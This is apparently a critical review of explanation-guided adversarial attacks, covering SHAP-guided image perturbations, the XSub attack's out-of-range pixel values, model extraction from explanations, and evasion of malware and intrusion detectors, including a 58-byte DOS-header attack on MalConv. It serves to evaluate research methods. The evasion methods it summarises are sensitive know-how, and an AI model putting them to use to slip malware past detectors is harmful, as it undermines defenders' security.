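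Matching attacks by eye is reasonable in principle. If the attacker's constraint is that people mustn't notice the change, a norm is only a stand-in for visibility. But a visual match needs a procedure, such as showing observers pairs of images and tuning both attacks until people spot the altered one equally often. Mollard and colleagues don't describe such a test, and their FGSM settings are hard to reconcile with one. Their bound of 0.2 is 51 of 255 brightness levels, whereas Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, limited most of their experiments to 16 levels because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all.

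### Rescaling both attacks to one bound

The missing numbers are easy to compute from the attacked images. Each row of results should include the average L0, L2 and L∞ of both attacks, measured after clipping pixels to the valid range.

To give the attacks a common L2 bound B, the experimenter multiplies each perturbation by B/‖δ‖₂, clips the image, and rescales if clipping has shortened the perturbation. On the animal faces, FGSM would need an ε of about 0.05 to match the SHAP attack's maximum L2 norm of 5.5. FGSM is a poor L2 attack, so the minimum baseline is a plain gradient step, and Carlini and Wagner's attack is better. That attack needed far less than 5.5 on CIFAR-10 images, which have a quarter as many values as the animal faces, so 5.5 is a very generous budget.

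An L∞ bound is harder to impose fairly. If the whole SHAP perturbation is scaled down to fit the bound, the scaling factor depends on its largest entry. When the strongest attribution is 10σ, its pixel moves by 0.5, and scaling that down to 0.2 leaves the weakest selected pixels moving by only 0.04. Clipping each pixel's change at the bound wastes less of the budget, but the experimenter must then retune ε. How the attack applies a limit can also matter a lot. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026), attacks that respected a per-pixel cap at every step kept up to 88 percentage points more of their success than attacks clipped at the end.

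If the cut-off is in place and ε is large enough, every selected pixel moves by the full bound, or as far as its range allows. The SHAP attack then becomes a sign attack on a subset of the pixels, and the magnitudes of their SHAP values no longer matter.

### Was it gradient masking?

Mollard and colleagues attribute FGSM's uneven results to gradient masking, which occurs when a model's gradients don't point towards the adversarial examples that exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes: operations without a usable derivative, randomness in the model, and very deep computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

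A confident classifier can have a milder version of the problem. When the computer rounds the softmax probability of the correct class to exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero at every pixel and FGSM changes nothing. SHAP values could well remain informative, because they don't depend on the loss and they average the model's output over many combinations of known and unknown pixels. The explanation is therefore possible.

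The evidence for the vanishing-gradient explanation is thin. Mollard and colleagues point out that FGSM's success varied a lot and that FGSM sometimes raised the network's confidence in the correct class. Both would also happen if a single step of 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, went too far. The gradient describes the loss near the original image, and the loss may have fallen again that far away. On an ImageNet network, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM halved accuracy at the smallest bounds they tried. Accuracy then stayed roughly constant up to 32 levels and fell further only as the noise began to destroy the images. In the SHAP comparison, FGSM did best with the smallest step, 0.01, and on the deepest network, where one might expect vanishing gradients first.

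Mollard and colleagues don't report how many steps their version of FGSM used. They credit it to Kurakin and colleagues, who describe both a one-step and an iterative attack. Overshooting is a good explanation if they used one step. If they used many small steps, a 52% error rate at 0.2 would be surprisingly low, and masking or a programming error would become more likely.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that masking is likely: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks don't, the success rate stops rising as the bound grows, or an unlimited attack succeeds less than 100% of the time. Passing all five tests doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample.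 For FGSM, it would help to plot the loss along the attack's direction from 0 to 0.2. The plot would suggest masking if the loss is flat from the start, or overshooting if it rises and then falls. Mollard and colleagues report none of these tests.

Their source on masking, *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020), does include such tests, but mainly on binary networks, whose weights can only be −1 or 1. On one of these, PGD with an L∞ bound of 8/255 left 26.98% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified. More steps didn't help the attack, and adversarial examples made on an ordinary network worked better, both signs of masking. Gupta and Ajanthan then multiplied the network's scores by a constant before the softmax, which leaves every prediction unchanged but keeps the gradient from vanishing. With this change, PGD left no images correctly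 classified. Square Attack, a random search that uses neither gradients nor explanations, left 0.41%.

So even if the masking were real, an attacker wouldn't necessarily need SHAP. With white-box access, they can rescale the scores or take the gradient of a score from before the softmax, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does. SHAP may also have the same problem. For example, *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) computes SHAP values for images using integrated gradients, which a layer with wrong gradients would also corrupt. Mollard and colleagues don't say which variant of SHAP they used.

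On ordinary networks, the choice of baseline matters more than masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns against relying on FGSM alone and recommends starting with PGD under L∞ and Carlini and Wagner's attack under L2. In Gupta and Ajanthan's experiments on four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM left 8% to 22% of images correctly classified at 8/255, while PGD left less than 1%. An attacker with the network's weights could have used either PGD or AutoAttack.

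### Importance under a shared budget

*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) is a fairer test of the idea behind the SHAP attack, that important pixels should change more. Shirian and Vadaei attacked ten robust networks under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all changes. The average change per value could not exceed 4/255, and each value also had its own cap, typically around 12/255. Their guided attack adds a term to the loss that rewards changes at pixels with a large gradient and penalises changes elsewhere. This attack had the same limits as three unguided attacks and beat the best of them by 2.5 to 17.7 points.

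They also replaced the importance map with controls while keeping the rest of the attack the same. These are the evasion rates, in per cent:

| Importance map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| Random | 14.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Inverted | 14.5 | 25.9 | 23.4 |
| Gradient | 19.6 | 37.9 | 36.8 |

A random map produced roughly a third to two fifths of the gain by concentrating the attack's changes on arbitrary pixels. The remaining 5 to 10 points come from choosing pixels that matter, although the map used to choose them is a plain gradient, not SHAP. In a separate comparison, ℓ1-APGD, an unguided attack designed for L1, was still stronger.

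At the same L1 budget, the guided attack also distorted the images more than the unguided ones did, according to measures of perceptual similarity. If Shirian and Vadaei had matched the attacks by eye, they would probably have given the guided attack a smaller budget, and its lead might have shrunk.

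## XSub, whose attacker receives explanations from the service

Most of the guided attacks so far need the network's weights. XSub is designed for an attacker who can only query a service that returns an explanation with each prediction. *XSUB* (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024) reports that changing a single pixel fools a CIFAR-10 network on up to 79.62% of images, compared with 28.87% for EG-Booster, and that XSub needs a constant number of queries. The 79.62% figure very probably depends on pixel values that no image file can store.

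### The golden sample and the swap

The attack is untargeted and works as follows:

1. Submit the image x and receive its label and its SHAP values, added up over the three colour channels of each pixel.
2. Pick another class at random, submit several images of that class, and keep the one with the highest single SHAP value. This is the "golden sample". The attacker can prepare one per class in advance.
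3. Replace the K highest-scoring pixels of x with the K highest-scoring pixels of the golden sample, in order of rank.

As a formula, this is

x′ = x − α · δₓ + β · δ_G

where δₓ contains the values of x's top K pixels and zeros everywhere else, and δ_G does the same for the golden sample. With α = β = 1, Vu and colleagues describe a plain swap. Larger values are meant to amplify its effect.

The formula gives a swap only if the top pixels of the two images are in the same place. Otherwise it blackens one pixel and adds colour to another, so K = 1 changes two pixels. Vu and colleagues say that K = 1 affects a single feature, so their code may differ from the formula.

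It is unclear why the golden sample should help, because a pixel's SHAP value depends on its position. In a linear model, the top pixel of a golden ship scores highly because of the weight at that position. If the attacker copies that pixel's colour to another position, a different weight applies, and the colour may even count against "ship". The swap can still work because it overwrites a pixel that supported the correct class, but a random colour might work just as well.

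### A pixel with a brightness of 20.6

Take a pixel with a brightness of 0.6 in the original and 0.8 at the same position in the golden sample. With α = β = 1, the result is 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.8, an ordinary pixel. With α = β = 100 it is

0.6 − 60 + 80 = 20.6

on a scale that ends at 1.

Clipping would reduce this value to 1, but Vu and colleagues don't describe any clipping. They scale pixels to between 0 and 1, then normalise each colour channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With α = β, the pixel ends up at the equivalent of 20.6 whether the swap comes before or after normalisation.

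XSub's test against Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a network's internal activations, suggests that the attacked images were not clipped. With α = 1, Beatrix caught 8.68% of them at β = 10 and 49.26% at β = 100. Clipping would turn any golden value of 0.1 or more into exactly 1 at both settings, so the two sets of images would be nearly identical and should be detected at nearly the same rate.

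Vu and colleagues show attacked images that look almost unchanged. But image software normally displays any pixel value above 1 as full brightness, so a value of 20.6 looks the same as a value of 1.

XSub names α = 100 and β = 1 as its best setting. The example pixel then becomes 0.6 − 60 + 0.8 = −58.6, or about −10 in the red channel if the swap comes after normalisation. The golden sample contributes almost nothing to either number, so XSub's highest success rate comes from a setting that hardly uses its main idea.

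### Why an L0 budget needs a range

As the linear formulas showed, an L0 budget restricts the attacker very little without limits on each feature. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.9 in a linear model and the attacker changes one pixel with a weight of 0.05. If the pixel must stay within the valid range, it can shift the lead by at most 0.05. Without that limit, the attacker can change the pixel by 20, which shifts the lead by 1.0 and flips the prediction.

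Without a range, changing any pixel with a nonzero weight works in such a model if the change is large enough. So the results at α = 100 can't show that SHAP picks good pixels. A control would apply the same amplification to a random pixel, but Vu and colleagues don't report one.

These changes are large when measured by the other metrics. The greatest possible L2 distance between two valid CIFAR-10 images is 55.4, which separates an all-black image from an all-white one. With α = 100 and β = 1, each of the three channels in a grey version of the example pixel would change by 59.2 before normalisation, giving an L2 length of 102.5.

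A complete L0 budget therefore states both k and the values that each feature may take, and the experimenter enforces that range before passing the input to the model. For ordinary image files, the experimenter also rounds each channel to one of 256 levels, so a service that accepts image files would never receive a value of 20.6. A service that accepts raw numbers could reject that value with a range check, a much simpler defence than Beatrix.

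### Where the 28.87% comes from

Vu and colleagues cite Amich and Eshete for the 28.87% and don't report running EG-Booster themselves. The number matches to the second decimal the published CIFAR-10 result for EG-Booster combined with HSJA, a label-only attack that had probably achieved almost nothing on its own. They evidently copied it, and the two experiments have little in common:

| | XSub, K = 1 | EG-Booster with HSJA |
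|---|---|---|
| Pixels the attack may change | 1 | All 1,024 |
| Largest change to one value | No stated limit | 0.3 |
| Network's accuracy before the attack | 82% | 86.41% |
| Test images | 9,806 | 10,000 |
| Success rate | 10.30% to 79.62% | 28.87% |

Each attack's budget allows changes that the other's forbids. For example, only EG-Booster can change two pixels by 0.1, and only XSub can change one pixel by 0.5. These success rates therefore wouldn't show which attack was better, even if the two networks were identical. The change from 0.6 to 20.6 is also 67 times EG-Booster's limit.

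Of the two XSub figures in the table, only the 10.30%, which is for α = 1, could come from an ordinary swap. Vu and colleagues report that XSub beats EG-Booster once α or β exceeds 5, but out-of-range pixels also become hard to avoid at those values. With β = 10, for instance, any golden value above 0.1 contributes more than the width of the valid range.

The test image counts are also odd. Vu and colleagues say they attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. They list 9,806 such images for CIFAR-10, but a network with 82% accuracy would get only about 8,200 of the 10,000 test images right. For their second dataset, Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), they list 3,925 correctly classified images at 88% accuracy, but that is the size of the whole validation set. Their success rate of about 80% on Imagenette may therefore include images the network already misclassified.

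### The one-pixel attack as an opponent

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) presents a natural unguided counterpart to XSub. Like XSub, the attack changes one pixel. It needs only the class probabilities that the model returns. It uses differential evolution, a search that improves a population of candidates. Each candidate specifies the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. In every round, the attack combines existing candidates to build new ones, and a new candidate replaces its parent if it fools the model better.

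The attack succeeded on 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% of correctly classified images from the standard CIFAR-10 test set for three networks. With 300 candidates and at most 50 rounds, it could use about 15,000 queries per image.

Su and colleagues also report 63.53% to 72.85%, which looks much closer to XSub's best result. Those rates are for a noisier version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle, and they include images that the networks had misclassified to begin with. The average change there was 123 to 145 levels out of 255 per channel, so these changes are at least of a size that fits the valid range. (Su and colleagues don't describe clipping either, and some of their starting colours fall outside the range.)

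XSub's plain swap succeeds on 10.30% of images, fewer than the search does. But it makes a single guess and never checks whether the guess worked, so it may well be the better attack for someone with only a few queries. Testing this requires an unguided attack that also makes one guess. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) also call for a baseline that differs only in lacking the explanation, in *SoK*, a survey of 25 attacks that use explanations to steal models or private data. For XSub, that baseline would be the success rate after recolouring one random pixel, which nobody has published for this network. On the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues found that random one-pixel changes eventually fooled the three networks on 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of images, but with many attempts per image. They report the number of attempts inconsistently, as 100 repeats in one place and 80,000 evaluations in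 another.

The 79.62% figure is much harder to explain as the result of a valid change. Su and colleagues' attack can try any valid one-pixel change, though it doesn't try them all. Even if Vu and colleagues' network is unusually fragile, it would be surprising if a single guess fooled more than twice as many images as thousands of guided trials. If pixel values are clipped and the swap comes before normalisation, α = 100 and β = 1 would turn the top pixel black in nearly every case.

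XSub reached 96.01% with K = 90, α = 1 and β = 3, settings that turn a golden value of 0.8 into 2.4. Su and colleagues cite an older local search that used no explanations and fooled about 98% of images by changing 30 to 33 pixels. It was tested on versions of two of the networks that Su and colleagues attacked. XSub's result with more pixels therefore doesn't show whether explanations help. A current comparison should use Sparse-RS with the same K and the same valid range.

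Vu and colleagues claim that XSub needs a constant number of queries, O(1), meaning that the number doesn't grow with the size of the problem. A constant number can still be large, since an attack capped at 15,000 queries is also O(1). XSub's number is probably small, but they don't report how many images they explain to find each golden sample, and a fair count includes those.

### Who can run DeepExplainer

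Vu and colleagues compute SHAP values with DeepExplainer but repeat Amich and Eshete's mistaken claim that SHAP has no access to the target model. According to SHAP's documentation, DeepExplainer requires "a differentiable model", and the user supplies either the PyTorch network or, in TensorFlow, its input and output tensors. The method passes contributions back through the network with a separate rule for each kind of node, which is impossible with access only to its predictions.

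DeepExplainer also needs a set of background inputs to compare with. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 of them, and the computation grows in proportion to the number used.

This mistake doesn't make XSub impossible. The company that runs the service has the network and could run DeepExplainer for its users. The attacker then needs no weights, but does need the service to

- return a score for every pixel, as opposed to a few highlighted regions
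- explain any image that the attacker submits, including candidates for the golden sample
- explain the predicted class without adding noise to the ranking.

If the service returns only predictions, the attacker has to spend queries on estimating the scores, and XSub's main advantage disappears.

"Black-box" is therefore a poor description of XSub's attacker. Oksuz and colleagues object to the term because it covers both a service that returns only a label and one that returns a full gradient. They recommend stating separately what the attacker knows about the model and what the service discloses.

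### What explanations reveal about the model

XSub uses an explanation only to find the top K pixels, although the full set of scores can reveal the model itself. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies a service that returns the plain gradient with each prediction. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w at every input, so one query reveals all the weights. An attacker who sees only predictions needs about one query per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image.

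A network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) takes more work to reconstruct. The network is linear between the boundaries where units switch on or off, so its gradient changes only at those boundaries. Milli and colleagues use binary search along a random line to find two points on either side of one boundary. Subtracting the gradients at those points gives that unit's weights, up to a sign that they recover afterwards. Reconstructing the whole network takes on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of input features, d. Without gradients, it takes roughly d times as many.

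For bigger networks, they trained a copy to match the target's outputs and gradients. These are the queries the copy needed to reach the same accuracy with and without gradients:

| Target network | With gradients | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer | 1 | about 1,000 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 100 | 10,000 |

For two deeper CIFAR-10 networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, the saving was only about tenfold. It almost vanished when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. Replacing the gradient with SmoothGrad, which averages it over noisy versions of the input, made practically no difference, so a service can't protect itself by smoothing its maps that way.

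SHAP values disclose a linear model almost as fast. In the earlier four-feature example, feature 2 had a weight of 3 and a mean of 0.2, so its SHAP value is 2.4 when the feature is 1 and −0.6 when it is 0. The attacker knows neither the weight nor the mean, but can divide the difference in SHAP values by the difference in inputs:

w₂ = (2.4 − (−0.6)) / (1 − 0) = 3

An attacker can calculate all the weights from the explanations of two inputs that differ in every feature. In that example, an attacker who did this would have found the best pair of features, which the SHAP ranking missed. XSub's attacker receives the information needed for this calculation but uses only the ranking.

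The evidence that SHAP leaks this much is weaker for images. Oksuz and colleagues report that an extraction attack guided by LIME and SHAP copied several simple tabular models with few queries, but that pixel-level explanations were not informative enough to help. Integrated gradients helped one image attack on two datasets but were less effective on CIFAR-10. The results for plain gradients may not apply to a service that returns SHAP maps of photographs.

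Explanation services like the one Milli and colleagues called "hypothetical" in 2018 now exist. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes feature attributions as built into the company's machine-learning platform. According to Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, the methods include integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values, and customers with their own models can adjust the precision. Whether an attacker sees the attributions depends on what those customers pass on to their users.

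A survey by Oksuz and colleagues describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submits their own records, learns how inputs relate to Shapley values, and reconstructs another person's private record from that person's explanation. The survey leaves out ordinary adversarial examples, and Vu and colleagues tested XSub only on two networks of their own, so neither shows that a deployed service's explanations make its model easier to evade.

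## Malware, network traffic and tabular records

An image attacker can set any pixel to any valid colour and still have an image. Someone who attacks a malware detector, an intrusion detector or a credit model has less freedom, because a program must still run, a connection must follow its protocol, and the entries in a record must agree with one another. These constraints make the usual budgets hard to interpret, and they may prevent the attacker from changing the features that an explanation ranks highest.

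### Norms on discrete and linked features

Many features in malware, network traffic and tabular data are discrete. Suppose each feature of a malware detector records whether a program did a certain thing, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every change then has size 1, so a perturbation of k features has an L0 of k, an L2 of √k and an L∞ of 1. L0 and L2 budgets therefore both limit only the number of features changed, while an L∞ budget allows no changes if it is below 1 and any number of changes otherwise.

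Raw bytes are worse, because their numerical values are only codes. In the machine code of most PCs, 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal", so changing that byte by 1, the smallest possible change, reverses the condition for the jump.

Features also depend on one another. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, sort the rules for network records into four families:

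- domain rules, such as no negative durations and only permitted protocols
- order rules, such as a maximum packet length no smaller than the mean
- gates, such as zeros in all TCP-only fields when the connection doesn't use TCP
- derived fields, such as a stored range that equals the maximum minus the minimum

A record might store a maximum packet length of 1,500, a mean of 600, a minimum of 40 and a range of 1,460. If an attacker lowers the maximum to 500, the range has to become 460 and the mean has to fall to 500 or less. The one intended change therefore alters three features, giving an L0 of 3, which exceeds a budget of one feature.

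Two attacks that change the same number of features can also differ in how hard those changes are to make. Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* that all pixels are equally easy to recolour, while a program has some features that are easy to change and others that are nearly impossible to change without breaking it.

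Some experimenters avoid norms altogether. The attack in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves a malicious network record x part of the way towards μ, the average harmless record:

x′ = x + ε(μ − x)

Here ε is the fraction of the way a record moves toward the target values, not a distance, so at ε = 0.5 an unusual record moves much further than a typical one. At ε = 1 every attacked record has the same values in every feature the attack may change. The paper also warns that a detector that labels everything as an attack would look perfectly robust in this test. Reports of an intrusion detector's evasion rate should therefore include its false-alarm rate.

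### The record and the traffic behind it

A feature-space attack changes only the numbers that a classifier receives, so it doesn't produce a program or traffic that an attacker could use. A problem-space attack does, because it changes the program or traffic itself before the classifier's software extracts the numbers.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues separate three conditions that a changed record might meet. It may satisfy a list of rules, resemble the records in a reference dataset, or be reconstructable, meaning that some real traffic would produce exactly those numbers. Rules are the easiest to check, but they omit many constraints. A record with three packets, a maximum packet length of 1,500 bytes and a total of a million bytes satisfies all the example rules above, but no traffic could produce it. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* likewise acknowledges that its feature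 limits don't guarantee that an attacker could produce a changed record.

An invalid record may never reach the classifier. *Tabular Bench*, a benchmark for attacks on tabular models, describes a monitoring system that quarantines and rejects any input that violates a constraint. In such a system, an invalid record counts as a failed attack even if the classifier would have misclassified it.

Explanations can also depend on impossible records. LIME and SHAP query the model on altered records, some of which may combine, say, a non-TCP connection with TCP flags. A feature can then rank highly because of how the model treats such records. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if a method queries only rule-valid records, it gives the same explanation for any two models that return the same information on those records.

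They built versions of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT that respect the rules more closely, though not at every query. For LIME, they then measured the correlation between the attributions and the fall in the model's score when features were replaced with their means. The correlation changed sign between the standard and rule-aware versions in 5 of 12 comparisons. This shows that the feature ranking depends on choices that have little to do with the model's behaviour on real traffic. An attacker still can't tell from the sign changes which ranking to prefer, because the two versions differ in how they sample as well as in repair, and replacing a feature with its mean can itself break a rule.

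### FGSM and PGD after repair

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how much of an ordinary attack survives when someone corrects the invalid records. They attacked a neural network on four standard intrusion-detection datasets with full access to its weights. They then passed each attacked record through a repair routine, which restores permitted values and the correct order of minimum, mean and maximum, sets inactive protocol fields to zero and recalculates derived fields. These are the average evasion rates at ε = 0.1, with continuous features scaled to between 0 and 1:

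| Attack | Before repair | After repair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.7% | 51.5% | 12.2 points |
| PGD | 74.6% | 58.8% | 15.8 points |

Each attack lost about a fifth of its success, and PGD's lead over FGSM shrank from 10.9 points to 7.3. Comparing two attacks on raw feature vectors may therefore give a different margin, or even a different winner, than comparing them on valid records.

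Repair weakens the attack because it can undo some of the changes. Such datasets store the protocol as a group of zeros with a single one, for example (0, 1, 0). FGSM at ε = 0.1 may turn this into (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), which describes no protocol. The repair routine has to replace it with a permitted pattern, and if that is the original one, the attack no longer changes the protocol.

An attacker's true success rate could be higher or lower than the repaired rates. Both attacks ignored the rules while searching, and an attacker who searched only among valid records might do better. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave that attack for future work. *TabAttackBench* (2025) describes one such method, Constrained Adaptive PGD, which accounts for the constraints during the attack. But repair can also push a record outside the budget. If an attack raises the maximum by 0.1 and lowers the minimum by 0.1, measured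 on the same scale, the recalculated range grows by 0.2. El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't report distances after repair, so some of the surviving successes may exceed ε. They also didn't test whether real traffic could produce any of the repaired records.

Repair could help or harm a guided attack. An attack that changes only a few features may break fewer rules than FGSM, which changes nearly all of them. But if SHAP ranks the stored range first and the attacker changes only that field, the repair routine recalculates it from the unchanged maximum and minimum, undoing the attack.

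### Explaining attacks that succeeded

The case study behind EG-Booster comes from *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, in which Amich and Eshete asked whether the features an attacker changed were responsible for the misclassification.

The experiments used three datasets: CuckooTrace, EMBER and MNIST. CuckooTrace contains 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malware, that were run in a sandbox. Its 1,549 features record which system functions, files and libraries each program used. EMBER contains a million Windows files, each described by about 2,350 features extracted without running the file. The attacks targeted five models on CuckooTrace, two on EMBER and one on MNIST.

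On the malware data, the unguided attack changed features one after another until the model classified the file as harmless. It only added features to CuckooTrace records and kept EMBER features within their permitted ranges. On MNIST, it added random noise to the background. The attack operated in feature space, so the malware results concern altered vectors rather than working programs.

Amich and Eshete then explained the model's output on each attacked input, with LIME for malware and SHAP for MNIST. For a detector with two classes, their two basic measures are

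precision = changed features that push towards "harmless" / all changed features

error = changed features that push towards "malware" / all changed features

If an attack changes ten features, of which six push towards "harmless", three push towards "malware" and one has no effect, its precision is 0.6 and its error is 0.3. An attacked input counts as highly correlated with its perturbation if the precision is above 0.5. On average across the eight models, 55% of attacked inputs passed this threshold, and the other 45% were described as loosely correlated. The average error was 0.36.

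The guided attack changed only features that supported the correct label, according to an explanation computed before the attack. "Accuracy" in this table is the share of inputs that the model still classified correctly after the attack.

| Data and model | Highly correlated, unguided | Accuracy, unguided | Accuracy, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace, neural network | 34.56% | 6.05% | 0% |
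| CuckooTrace, logistic regression | 34.96% | 21.75% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace, random forest | 36.09% | 18.61% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace, decision tree | 66.85% | 7.8% | 1.41% |
| CuckooTrace, extra trees | 33.41% | 16.27% | 0% |
| EMBER, LightGBM | 95.03% | 56.06% | 27.16% |
| EMBER, neural network | 96.72% | 12.08% | 11.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 44.31% | 33.1% | 24.67% |

Guidance made the attack more effective against every model. Average accuracy was 21.5% after the unguided attack and 8.1% after the guided one. The comparison is cleaner than most because the two attacks differ only in which features they may change.

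The 45% figure is less stable across datasets. The loosely correlated share was 59% on CuckooTrace, 56% on MNIST and 4% on EMBER, and five of the eight models used CuckooTrace. The MNIST figure isn't surprising, because the attack there was random noise and 49.4% of its changes pushed the wrong way, about what chance would give.

The measure's definition also conflicts with the results. Amich and Eshete define it as the share of all attacked inputs that are highly correlated, and an input counts as highly correlated only if it also fools the model. LightGBM still classified 56.06% of the attacked inputs correctly, so its share could be at most 43.94%, but the reported share is 95.03%. They probably either divided by the number of successful attacks or left out the requirement that an input fool the model.

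The measure also does not predict where guidance helps. The largest gain, 28.9 points, came on LightGBM, where 95% of attacks were already highly correlated. If loosely correlated attacks wasted effort, the models with the most of them should have gained the most. Against the random forest, the guided attack reduced accuracy to zero even though, on average, 51% of its changes still pushed towards "malware" according to LIME. Amich and Eshete acknowledge that LIME's linear approximation may describe a random forest badly.

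It is also unclear how LIME could guide the attack on CuckooTrace, where the attack may change only features that are 0. Amich and Eshete describe LIME as setting random features to 0 and observing the model's output, which has no effect on features that are already 0. Melis and colleagues' attacker had the same problem with absent components. Standard LIME, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues describe it, instead draws random values around the record. If the software Amich and Eshete used did this, absent features could have received useful scores.

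Neither attack had a fixed budget, and the published results don't include how many features each one changed. The unguided attack was also weak because, as described, it never undoes a change that makes detection more likely. If the detector returns a score, an attacker could add one feature at a time, query the detector, and keep the feature only if the "malware" score falls. Against logistic regression, this finds every useful addition with at most 1,549 queries and without an explanation. LIME also needs queries, but Amich and Eshete don't count them.

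### Fifty-eight bytes in a file header

MalConv is a neural network that detects malware from a file's raw bytes. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) used integrated gradients to find which parts of a file MalConv relies on.

They used an empty file as the baseline input instead of a file of zeros, because MalConv gave a file of zeros a 20% chance of being malware. MalConv represents each byte by eight numbers, so they averaged the eight attributions to get one score per byte, then added up the scores within each region of the file.

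The program's code strongly influenced MalConv's output, but two of the headers, which Windows uses to load the file, had more influence. Bytes in the DOS header also affected the output, although Windows almost entirely ignores this header, which is left over from an older operating system. Demetrio and colleagues concluded that the network had learned accidental regularities in headers rather than signs of malicious behaviour.

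Demetrio and colleagues then let an attack change only 58 bytes of the DOS header. It fooled MalConv on 52 of 60 malware files, or 87%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 76% to 93%. They add that a human analyst wouldn't be fooled, since anyone could replace the altered header with a normal one.

Demetrio and colleagues present their attack as needing far fewer bytes than earlier ones that append bytes to the end of a file. Amich and Eshete put one such earlier attack at 2 to 10 kilobytes, which is 35 to 177 times as much as the newer attack uses. But Demetrio and colleagues took their comparison from the literature and didn't run a padding attack on the same 60 files. A padding attack allowed 10 kilobytes might have succeeded with fewer.

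The size of the perturbation also depends on how changes are counted. *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2021) describes the same attack as "a little over 8000" byte modifications, because the attack rewrote the same 58 bytes in each of 150 rounds. The finished file differs from the original in at most 58 places. A perturbation budget should use this smaller number, since the larger one measures the attacker's work.

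The explanation played a limited part in the attack. It drew attention to the headers, but the highest attributions fell on headers other than the one the attack changed. Demetrio and colleagues chose the DOS header because Windows ignores most of it and because altering it would expose MalConv's weakness plainly. They then used an ordinary gradient to pick the new byte values, with a strategy borrowed from an earlier padding attack. They did not run the same gradient attack on 58 bytes elsewhere in the file that could be changed harmlessly. If that control worked equally well, the explanation would have helped reveal the network's weakness without helping to exploit it.

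### A random ranking as the control

Rosenberg and colleagues ran a control. They attacked a LightGBM detector trained on EMBER's 2,381 features. This is a problem-space attack because it produced altered files, which they describe as still working.

In the attack by Rosenberg and colleagues, the attacker trains a substitute neural network and uses an explanation method to rank the features behind its output for the malware file. The attacker keeps the ranked features that are easy to change safely and changes them one at a time until the target model classifies the file as harmless. The control uses a random ranking instead. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four explanation methods tested (SHAP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation). The numbers of changed features are averages over successful attacks.

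| Substitute's training data and features, compared with the target's | Evasion rate, explanations | Evasion rate, random | Features changed, explanations | Features changed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same features | 37.66% to 37.71% | 36.36% | 3.45 to 3.47 | 4.10 |
| Different data, same features | 34.38% to 35.06% | 11.54% | 3.79 to 3.86 | 3.63 |
| Different data, different features | 34.01% to 34.42% | 0.11% | 3.87 to 3.91 | 7.91 |

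When the substitute had the same data and features as the target, the explanation improved the attack by about 1.3 points and let the attacker change about 0.6 fewer features per file. That makes sense if the list of safe features is short. An attacker who works through most of the list will make nearly the same changes in any order, so the ranking affects how soon the attack succeeds more than whether it does. The choice of explanation method made almost no difference.

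When the attacker knows less, the explanations appear to add 23 to 34 points. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as proof that explanations help in realistic conditions, but it is hard to see why the control dropped so sharply. The control's random ranking doesn't depend on the substitute's training data, so the new data can't make it worse. The target also barely changed, with an accuracy of 97.23% instead of 97.57%. The substitute may also help choose the new feature values, in which case a worse substitute would choose worse values. But that should also have hurt the guided attacks, which lost only about 3 points.

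The last row is even stranger. The attacker and the target each used half of the features, and 32% of all features belonged to both halves. About a third of the attacker's features were therefore useless. That might waste a third of a random ranking's changes, but it should not eliminate 99% of its successes. Rosenberg and colleagues do not explain the drop. If they drew only one random ranking for each setting, an unlucky draw could have had a large effect. Until someone repeats the control with many random rankings, the 1.3-point result is easier to trust than the 34-point result.

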